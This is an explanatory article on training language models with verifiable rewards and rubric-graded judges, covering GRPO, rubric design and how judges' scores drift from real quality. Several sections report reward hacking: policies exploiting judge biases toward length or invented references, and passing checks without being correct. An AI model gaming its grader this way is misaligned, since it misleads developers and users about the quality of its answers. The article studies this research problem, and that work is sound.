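# Will better graders keep widening the range of tasks AI can be trained on?

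## What makes a task trainable, and what the two forecasts claim

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then train it further. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The grader can be a program, a person or a second language model, and a language model used this way is called a judge.

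An earlier version of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, took its scores from a reward model, a network that developers trained on pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, kept that method's objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, and named the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The function is ordinary code that, for example, compares a final answer with the answer key or runs a program against its unit tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that this change removes both the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them. In a review of the year 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted on his blog, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto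 new major stage" of training.

People want models to do many tasks that no program can check, such as giving sound medical advice or writing a research plan worth a year's work. Developers have started to use judges for these tasks, and the two forecasts disagree about how much this will widen the range of trainable tasks.

### How a score changes a model

Most RLVR systems use an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make the words in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable. It repeats this process with new questions. The older standard algorithm needed a second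 network, about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average as that estimate, so it doesn't need the second network.

The size of the push that an answer receives is its advantage:

```
A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G) ) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)
```

r_i is the score of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question eight times and gets it right twice, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

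An answer's advantage therefore depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If a grader's scores for eight essays are spread evenly between 0.61 and 0.64, the top essay still gets an advantage of about 1.5, even if the spread is only noise. Dr. GRPO, one of several later variants that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists, drops this division to reduce bias. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, though some leave it out to encourage exploration.

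*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the R1-Zero model on more than five million scored answers, with 32 questions per training step, 16 answers per question and 10,400 steps. All the scores came from rules that checked whether the final answer was correct, whether the code passed its test cases, and whether the output had the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this training because it had found that a model being trained comes to exploit them in long runs.

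### Which tasks meet the conditions

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, put the general idea into the form of a law in July 2025. His "verifier's law", in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, holds that a task is easy to train on in proportion to how easy it is to verify. It rests on five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
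3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

Karpathy's November 2025 list, which Willison (2025) quotes, has three conditions. The environment must be resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (the model can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). The first condition, which is not on Wei's list, excludes a good deal of ordinary work, such as a salesperson's first meeting with a client, which cannot be repeated.

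Wei's main evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet his first four conditions and that models have since solved most of those benchmarks. This supports the half of the law about checkable tasks. It supports the other half much less, because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that failed the conditions would have struggled to become popular.

Sudoku is an easy task to train on. Solving a puzzle takes many trials, but a computer can check a finished grid almost instantly, and everyone agrees on whether it is correct. Each grid is either right or wrong, so a single grid doesn't give a continuous reward, though Wei notes that averaging over many examples does.

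Code with tests comes close. Reading someone else's program to see whether it works is slow, but once someone has written a good set of tests, each attempt takes seconds to check. The weakness is that a wrong program can pass if the tests cover too little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual look-up and games as the verifiable domains, names passing the check without being correct as one remaining way for RLVR to fail.

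The best check on medical advice would be what happens to the patient, but developers can't wait for that during training. They instead use a judge with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained this way that responded to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters. The response failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

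A research proposal is harder still to check. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can state in a sentence but which would take years to test. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) accept that carrying out every proposed plan is infeasible. They had a language model extract research goals and rubrics from published papers, then used a frozen copy of the starting model to grade plans from the model being trained against those rubrics. For the final evaluation they recruited human experts, who had 45 minutes for each pair of plans. At that pace, experts would need about two million hours to grade R1-Zero's five million answers.

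A judge therefore grades quickly and at scale, and gives scores finer than pass or fail. It cannot make people agree on what a good answer is, and researchers have to measure how closely its scores track quality for each judge and each kind of task. The dispute over the future of this training is mostly about Wei's low-noise condition.

### A test for "trainable"

Wei's and Karpathy's conditions help predict where training will work, but finding out whether it has worked takes a measurement. For the two forecasts, a task is trainable if further training against an available grader still raises quality as judged by blinded experts, meaning that qualified people prefer answers from after the extra training to those from before it, without knowing which are which. The test excludes the grader's own score because that score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for quality that training maximises, and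 it nearly always goes up.

Goel and colleagues came close to running this test. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgments. That model came from step 100 of training, so the task was trainable with that grader at least up to that point. From about step 120, the grader's score kept rising, but the score from a stronger judge not used in training began to diverge from it. Whether a task is trainable therefore depends on the grader and the amount of training, and a task that passes at step 100 can fail at step 300.

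A trained model can also win the overall comparison but lose on specific criteria. The same experts judged the trained model's plans sounder and more likely to lead to good results, but those plans won only 43.7% of comparisons on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. Anyone who applies the test has to decide beforehand which question to ask the experts.

In the medical case, the evidence points the other way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that training raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. But language models did all of this scoring, including on the physicians' criteria, so the result is a strong warning but not a failed test. Most of the evidence in this field has the same gap, because experts are slow and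 expensive and researchers use stronger models as judges instead. Goel and colleagues observe that a developer training the strongest model available has no stronger judge to use.

### Why agreement with experts is not enough

Developers routinely test a judge by measuring how often it agrees with experts on answers the experts have already marked, then use it for training if the agreement is high. This is a sensible way to reject bad judges, but it can't show that a judge is good, because the marked answers are ordinary and training soon stops producing ordinary answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reward models in training score only what the current policy writes, so their accuracy on a benchmark of other models' outputs may be misleading.

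Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 99 answers in 100. The exception is a type of answer that cites impressive but nonexistent references, which the judge gives full marks. If the policy writes a group of 16 answers to each question, roughly one group in seven will include an answer of this type. Each time, it earns a high advantage and the type becomes a little more common, until it appears in every group. The same judge still agrees with experts on 99 in 100 of the original answers, but it is usually wrong about the answers the policy now writes.

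*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise varies in direction, so it largely cancels over many updates, though it slows learning. Bias is harmless if it is the same for every answer. If a judge adds five points to each one, the group's average also rises by five points and no advantage changes. Bias that differs between answers, such as extra credit for length, does damage because GRPO rewards it in the same way as quality. The paper describes reward hacking as growth in the average bias of the policy's answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) accordingly looks for a widening gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's, since a fixed bias in either one only moves its curve up or down.

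This happens in practice. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge that had agreed with a panel of stronger judges on about 83% of medical criteria when it graded an untrained model. During training, the share of the judge's newly awarded credits that every panel member rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

A single agreement figure also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared how well judges could tell whether citations in research reports support the claims attached to them. Judges with similar overall accuracy differed considerably in how often they passed bad citations and how often they failed good ones. This difference matters for training because a judge that fails a good answer wastes it, while one that passes a bad answer rewards the policy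 for a mistake it may then repeat.

A more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges mark each criterion in two ways, as true or false and on a scale from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two judges, the scale made the verdicts less accurate in all four settings, but the policies trained on it did better in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because a finer scale produces fewer ties, and the advantage formula gives no training signal when answers tie. The gains were small, mostly under 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy was measured as agreement with three larger models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related gap for reward models. Its accuracy scores are good predictors of how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but the outcome of training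 also depends on whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same base model.

### The two forecasts

Widening is the forecast that the set of trainable tasks will keep growing because graders keep improving. It is false if judges, rubrics and checking tools improve but blinded experts still see no gain from further training on previously untrainable tasks.

Stall is the forecast that this growth will stop when judges' scores no longer track quality under training. It is false if developers keep using judges' scores to extend training to tasks that no program can check, and blinded experts keep preferring the results.

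Both forecasts could be wrong. If judges kept up but the cost of running them or a shortage of good tasks halted the expansion, the widening forecast would have failed, but not for a reason that supports the stall forecast.

Graders could stall without AI capability stalling. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, names two ways models can improve at work nobody can verify: generalisation from other training, which he is not confident about ("fingers crossed"), and imitation, which he considers weaker. A model could become a much better medical adviser in either way while every grader of medical advice remained useless for training, so a better adviser would not by itself refute the stall forecast. Conversely, even with a perfect grader, a model learns nothing from a problem so hard that none of its sampled answers solves it, because every score in the group is then zero. DAPO, another variant of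 GRPO, filters such problems out.

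## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Developers who train models on open-ended tasks mostly keep the GRPO procedure that works for mathematics and change only where the scores come from. A judge gives each answer in the group a yes or a no on every criterion in the prompt's rubric. Ordinary code then adds up the weights of the criteria the answer met, and GRPO uses the total as that answer's score.

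### From verdicts to a score

One rubric that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Recommending about 150 mEq has a weight of 5, explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first has a weight of 4, and interpreting one of the patient's blood values has a weight of 2. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

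```
r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j
```

w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion and code in place of the judge.

A criterion can also describe a fault, in which case its weight is negative. Negative weights don't work in the formula as it stands, because they shrink the denominator and a good answer can then score more than 1. Gunjal and colleagues get round this by phrasing faults in positive form, such as "avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. With the original signs, the formula becomes:

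```
r = ( Σ_merits w_j · c_j  +  Σ_faults |w_j| · (1 − c_j) ) / Σ |w_j|
```

Take a question about treating a minor burn at home. The rubric gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for listing signs that call for a doctor, 2 for advising a clean dressing, and −4 for recommending ice. The highest possible total is 14. The policy writes four answers:

| Answer | Cool water (5) | When to see a doctor (3) | Dressing (2) | Recommends ice (−4) | Score | Advantage |
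|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no | 11/14 = 0.79 | +1.26 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10/14 = 0.71 | +0.70 |
| C | no | yes | no | no | 7/14 = 0.50 | −0.98 |
| D | yes | no | yes | yes | 7/14 = 0.50 | −0.98 |

The mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.128, which gives the advantages in the last column. A beats B by one point, and the order depends on the weights. If the penalty for recommending ice were 2 points instead of 4, B would come first.

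*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes another way to handle faults, which is to tally positive and negative points separately. If code subtracts the negative tally from the positive one and divides by the highest possible positive total, the four answers score 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.30. These scores look harsher, but the advantages are exactly the same, because the two scales differ only by a shift and a stretch applied equally to every answer in the group. The choice matters if the code cuts negative scores off at zero, or if the developer uses a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

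### What a single number loses

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every word in it. Training makes answer B's recommendation of ice more probable because B scored well relative to a weak group. It makes answer D's sound advice about cool water less probable because D scored poorly relative to its group. Much of this averages out over many groups, since recommending ice always loses an answer 4 points, but the signal about any one criterion is noisy. *CriPO* (2026) identifies this as one of two persistent problems in rubric training. The other is that a criterion has no effect on the update if no answer in the group meets it, however much weight it has.

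Several groups have responded by changing how criteria are combined into a reward. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, added vetoes, so that failing a critical criterion cancels the points from all the others. With a veto on ice, B and D would both score zero, and B's advantage would fall from +0.70 to −0.95. *AdvancedIF* (2025) is stricter and gives a reward of 1 only when an answer meets every criterion. That standard is clear, but all four burn answers would score zero, so the policy would learn nothing from them. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, divide criteria into requirements, penalties, and bonuses that raise the reward when met but don't lower it when missed.

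The weighted sum also gives C and D the same score, even though C only leaves things out and D contains harmful advice. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a statistical model from educational testing. The model infers an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, using estimates of how hard each criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates good answers from weak ones. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (October 2026) instead groups criteria by the capability they test and tries to preserve the gains in each capability during the update. It reports improvements of up to 7.43 points over the starting model on science questions.

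For all these losses, a sum of several verdicts has a statistical advantage over a single one. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, work out how random judging errors combine. If the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total is the variance of one verdict divided by an effective number of criteria:

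```
M_eff = ( Σ |w_j| )² / Σ w_j²
```

For the burn rubric this is 196/54, or about 3.6, so the random error in the score is roughly half that of a single verdict. Errors that the criteria share do not cancel. A judge that overrates confident writing will be too generous on all four criteria, and adding criteria won't fix that.

### Other ways to score an open-ended answer

The simplest alternative is to ask the judge for one overall score, usually from 1 to 10. This needs no rubric, but the judge has to decide what matters each time. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a request to translate a short greeting into Spanish. A judge giving a single score awarded 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. The judge gave them 95 and 0 when it used a checklist that covered whether the text was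 in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate.

A judge can also read the whole rubric in one call and weigh the criteria itself. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with the fixed weighted sum and got the strongest results overall when the judge did the weighing. They describe fixed weights as more controllable but potentially brittle. When the judge does the weighing, however, nobody can see which criteria lowered an answer's score. Bhattarai and colleagues had the judge return a separate score for each criterion in a single call. Their training graded 2,048 answers at every step, so with five to ten criteria per question, a separate call for each criterion would have meant 10,000 to 20,000 calls per step.

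In pairwise comparison, the judge decides which of two answers is better, so it doesn't need to keep to an absolute scale. However, comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. Comparative scoring has still been used to train very large models. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on an open model with a trillion parameters, describes a "group arena" reward for subjective tasks, combined with rubrics. The developers' scoring system, which also ran code tests and reward models, could handle 40,000 requests at once.

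A trained reward model is the oldest of the alternatives. It can score an answer without writing a judgment, but its criteria are hidden in its weights. Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to rely too much on superficial features such as length and formatting.

These methods can also be combined. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined a rubric score, an overall score and, where the prompt set explicit limits such as a word count, a code check. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well judges rank answers, one of their judges scored 66.3 with the overall score alone, 72.2 with the rubric alone, 76.5 with both, and 78.1 with the code checks added. This suggests that an overall score catches something that separate criteria miss, such as whether the parts of an answer fit together. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation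 to Structured Criteria* (2026) also cites work in which combining code-based and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

### Do rubrics train better models than single scores?

Much of the evidence comes from medicine because it has HealthBench, a large benchmark that already includes rubrics. According to Mehta and colleagues, HealthBench has 5,000 multi-turn conversations about health between users and models, and physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, about ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, communication, awareness of context and other qualities. A language model judges whether each new response meets them.

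Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, on about 20,000 science questions. Larger language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the trained model's answers. For comparison, the team also trained the same model on a direct score from 1 to 10. The best rubric-trained models beat the models trained on direct scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so 31% means a score 1.31 times as high.

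The 7% on GPQA-Diamond deserves more trust than the HealthBench figure because it is more independent of the training setup: scoring means comparing the chosen option with the answer key. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the final scorer. It did the final scoring with the physicians' criteria instead of the machine-written ones from training, but a model trained to satisfy lists of criteria still has an advantage on a test made of such lists.

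A second experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. The team trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 of its other prompts. Training on a direct score gave 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each response with a reference answer, while still giving one score, raised this to 31.7%. A rubric written without the reference answer reached 32.0%, and one written from it reached 35.9%. Either the rubric or the reference answer alone added about eight points over the direct score, and using both added about four more.

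The weights made little difference. Gunjal and colleagues sorted criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A model trained without these labels scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with them, and leaving out the pitfalls changed nothing. The team suspects the machine-written pitfalls did not cover the mistakes the model made. A model trained on the essential criteria alone scored lower, at 34.9%, so the rubric's breadth seems to have mattered more than its exact weights.

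Rubrics helped most when the judge was small. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 22.0% under direct scoring and 26.7% under rubric scoring. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 25.3% and 27.9%. The pattern isn't smooth, since the gain was only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge and 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The result still matters for cost, because the developer has to run the judge at every training step. Weng and colleagues found that a training step took 313 seconds with rule-based scoring and 563 seconds with a model as judge. Using a faster judge that worked while the model being trained was still writing cut the 563 seconds to 337.

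*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* offers a cleaner comparison, because the same judge graded with and without a checklist. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. It first saw answers of varying quality, so that it could list the ways an answer might fail. It then scored pairs of answers from 0 to 100 on each item, and code checked the items it could. The answer with the higher weighted average counted as the better one in each pair. The last step was direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than GRPO. DPO works from a fixed set of pairs and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The other graders in the comparison went through the same procedure.

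| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Reward model (Skywork) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

The judge made the model worse on all five benchmarks without a checklist and better on all five with one. The reward model did best on the two benchmarks that test general helpfulness, but lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. The checklist's gain was smallest, at 1.3 points, on IFEval, where code does the scoring, while language models do most of the scoring on the other four.

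IFEval also has flaws. It tests 25 kinds of constraint, such as word counts and forbidden characters, and Mehta and colleagues point out that a model can pass by writing nonsense that avoids commas. Benchmarks scored by a program are hard to sway with persuasive writing, but they are narrow and can miss the improvements that rubrics are meant to produce.

### When the training judge does not do the final scoring

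Some damage from training is clear only to an outside judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two outside judges preferred the untrained medical model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all of them. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller decline.

Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory report both kinds of score for one run. A language model turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a rubric and a source passage. Only the judge saw the passage, so it could check the policy's answers against it. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on unseen rubrics from 26.1% to 71.7%, as scored by the judge used in training. On four outside benchmarks scored by matching answers, the average gain was 5.1 points.

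The largest of those gains were about eight points on each of two versions of the GPQA science questions. But the untrained model had scored 24% and 25%, about what guessing would score with four options, so part of the gain may come from learning to work through a question and commit to an answer rather than from getting better at science. The team did only one training run and did not compare its judge's grades with human grades. It acknowledges that testing on unseen rubrics cannot rule out reward hacking when the same family of judge does the grading.

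Huang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Rubicon, using only about 5,000 examples and a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. Training on creativity and empathy alone lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, by 5.9 points, while training on instruction-following alone lowered its score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. The team called this a "seesaw effect", so they trained the model in stages, first on strict instructions and then on creative work.

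The finished model gained 5.2 points on average across seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following. Results on programmatically scored tests were mixed. Scores fell by 1.9 points on IFEval, 2.7 on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. They rose by 4.5 on Collie, a test of writing under constraints, and by 4.2 on the 2024 AIME, which is about one more problem solved on a 30-question exam. Huang and colleagues also had people rate the model's answers and observed that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect those ratings.

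Weng and colleagues later tested Rubicon on five benchmarks and found an average gain of 2.4 points over its starting model. Its scores rose on all three writing and chat benchmarks, which are scored by language models, but fell on both instruction-following benchmarks, which are scored by programs. Training the same starting model with their own mixture of rubric, overall score and code checks raised its scores on all five, by 4.7 points on average. The training data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture, but it shows that training on rubrics doesn't have to lower instruction-following scores.

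The results with expert-written rubrics are more encouraging. Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. The share of criteria it met on unseen prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two instruction-following benchmarks built by other teams, with their own model judges. This too was a single run, by a company that sells such data. A smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), also with expert-written criteria and a 4-billion-parameter model, raised the rubric score only from 0.756 to 0.795, and the model's training score began to decline after the third pass through the data.

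Surge AI has also applied the method to a much larger model, GLM 4.6, which has 355 billion parameters. It trained the model in CoreCraft, a simulated company where the model handles customer-support work with software tools. According to *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), the reward was the share of criteria met, and each criterion tested a specific fact that the judge could check against the state of the simulation. The model's success rate on unseen CoreCraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also rose on three outside benchmarks of tool use, where programs do most of the scoring: from 91.0% to 95.5% on function calling, from 68.7% to 76.1% on retail customer service, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on long tasks with many tools.

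These are the clearest gains from rubric training that don't depend on a judge's opinion. They come from work where most of what matters leaves a record that someone can check, which is much less true of medical advice or a research plan.

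## Rubrics written by machines

Surge AI had experts write its rubrics, but experts work slowly and reinforcement learning requires a great many prompts. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. About 27% of these are medical and average more than 30 criteria each, which makes roughly 900,000 medical criteria, 18 times as many as physicians wrote for HealthBench. Having physicians write that many would be expensive, and a developer would have to go back to them whenever the policy became too good for the existing criteria.

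One general rubric for all medical questions would be much cheaper, but it works less well. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that, among human-written rubrics of different generality, those written for the particular question were consistently better at distinguishing a good answer from one written to the wrong criteria. Goel and colleagues saw a similar effect in training. According to a stronger judge, a 4-billion-parameter model met 29.7% of criteria when trained with both general guidelines and criteria for each research goal, but only 20.9% when trained without the specific criteria. Many projects rely on people to write the questions as well, according to *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026).

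A model asked to write a rubric from the prompt alone often produces criteria that are generic, invented or unrelated to what real answers contain, a problem *RubricHub* calls "rubric drift". Developers therefore give the rubric writer more to work from, and their choice of material largely determines whether the rubric contains any knowledge that the policy lacks.

### Reference answers

For *RubricHub*, Li and colleagues had several frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each write a rubric for every question. They gave each model a finished answer to the question and a list of principles, such as testing only one thing per criterion. A model then merged the rubrics, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.

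A merged rubric tends to give similar scores to all good answers. To fix this, a model looked at two of the highest-scoring answers and added criteria for what made them exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become "Does the code handle an edge case efficiently?" The finished rubrics are hard enough that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scores only about 0.6 out of 1 on average.

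The team tested each step by training a 14-billion-parameter base model, one that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, on medical questions:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| Written by GPT-5.1 from the prompt alone | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With reference answers and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several rubric writers | 65.0 | 75.6 |
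| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The simplest rubric produced 38 of the 43 points gained on HealthBench, and the later steps all helped, but much less. Part of the 38-point gain was easy to get, since Qwen's own assistant version of the model scores 46.7. Still, rubrics for the same questions can differ a lot in value. When the team replaced the rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset with its own, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1, though newer models writing the rubrics may explain much of this.

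These rubrics do contain knowledge that the policy lacks, because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro have far more medical knowledge than a 14-billion-parameter model. It is less clear how much of that knowledge the policy acquired. After extra training on answers from GPT-5.1, the small model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, well above the 49.3 of Gemini 3 Pro, which had helped write the rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, which is graded against an answer key, the small model scored 58.5 and Gemini scored 90.8. The small model probably became very good at covering the points that medical rubrics list, rather than better at medicine than Gemini.

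The method also depends on having better models than the one in training. If a reference answer omits something, the rubric may omit it too. Using several writers reduces that risk, but they may all miss the same thing.

### Published papers

A published paper records what its authors learned by doing the work, so it can supply knowledge without a stronger model. Goel and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and describe up to three of its new ideas. For each idea, the model described the problem the researchers faced before they had the idea, then wrote 15 criteria for a good plan and a reference plan. Claude Sonnet 4 cut the 15 criteria to 10 and kept the best example from each paper. This produced 6,872 training problems in machine learning. The policy received only the problem, while the grader also received the criteria and the reference plan.

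One problem is to design a system that improves the documentation language models use to work with software tools. About half of the rubric's criteria repeat requirements in the problem, such as full automation. The others come from the paper's solution, such as that the system should learn by trial and error and use successive versions to decide when to stop revising.

Human experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This is better evidence than most machine-written rubrics have, but it doesn't show how a good plan of a different kind would score. A plan that fixed the documentation without trial and error would lose credit even if it worked.

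The rubrics contain hindsight that the policy lacks, but much of what the policy learned seems to have been more general. A model trained only on medical problems improved by a relative 15% on machine-learning problems, as scored by three frontier models. Medical rubrics can't have taught it machine learning, so it presumably learned habits of good planning. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training may be "eliciting" abilities the model already had.

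Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model on the reference plans cut the share of criteria it met from 12.0% to 3.4%, because the model picked up the plans' style and began to miss requirements stated in the problem. Reinforcement learning with the rubrics raised the share to 21.7%, even when the same small model was the grader.

### Contrasts between strong answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why a rubric needs to be most accurate among the best answers. In the standard form of this training, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model, the ideal result is a policy with these probabilities:

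```
π_r(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β )
```

π_0(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the exponential, high-scoring answers count for far more than the rest. Suppose the starting model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The trained model then draws 63% of its answers from what used to be the top tenth, and less than 1% from the bottom half. A rubric could rank the whole bottom half wrongly and do almost no harm, but mistakes near the top affect most of what the trained model writes.

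The starting model rarely writes such answers, so the team collected them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt, and a judge used it to score the collected answers. GPT-4.1 then compared the top two and revised the rubric to capture what distinguished them. Repeating this made the rubric's distinctions finer. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

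The team trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on each kind of rubric and compared the results with Qwen's finished version of the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite generated the "good" answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro the "great" ones, while a wider range of strong models supplied the diverse pairs.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
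| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

The refined rubrics also stayed useful for longer during training. Models trained on the first rubric, or on one refined with only a single pair, peaked early and then got worse.

The win rates call for some caution because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. The team used one model for both jobs so that differences between two models' preferences wouldn't confuse the comparison. HealthBench is more independent because physicians wrote its criteria, and it shows a smaller improvement. The rubrics also remained poor at separating strong answers. On pairs of answers from the finished Qwen model, their scores matched GPT-4.1's choices only 40.3% of the time before refinement and 47.9% after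 refinement with diverse pairs, counting ties as errors.

The extra knowledge in these rubrics comes from the stronger models' answers, so the best model in the world would gain less from this method. *ActReview* (2026), which trains a model to write peer reviews, adds the policy's own drafts to the comparison, alongside a human-written or reference-style review and one from a strong model, so the rubric can address that policy's mistakes. But the rubrics don't change once reinforcement learning begins, so they can't cover faults that appear later.

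### Comparisons made during training

Some developers keep adding criteria during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers at a time and turned the differences into new criteria. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, did better on a fixed test set than the same model trained on human-written rubrics alone or on a judge's overall score. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the policy had not simply learned to satisfy them.

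This method lets the rubric reflect what the policy has started to do, which no expert could know in advance. It can guard against the fake-reference problem, where a rare fault earns high marks and spreads, provided that the model making the comparisons detects the fault. If that model also favours invented references, it may write a criterion that rewards them.

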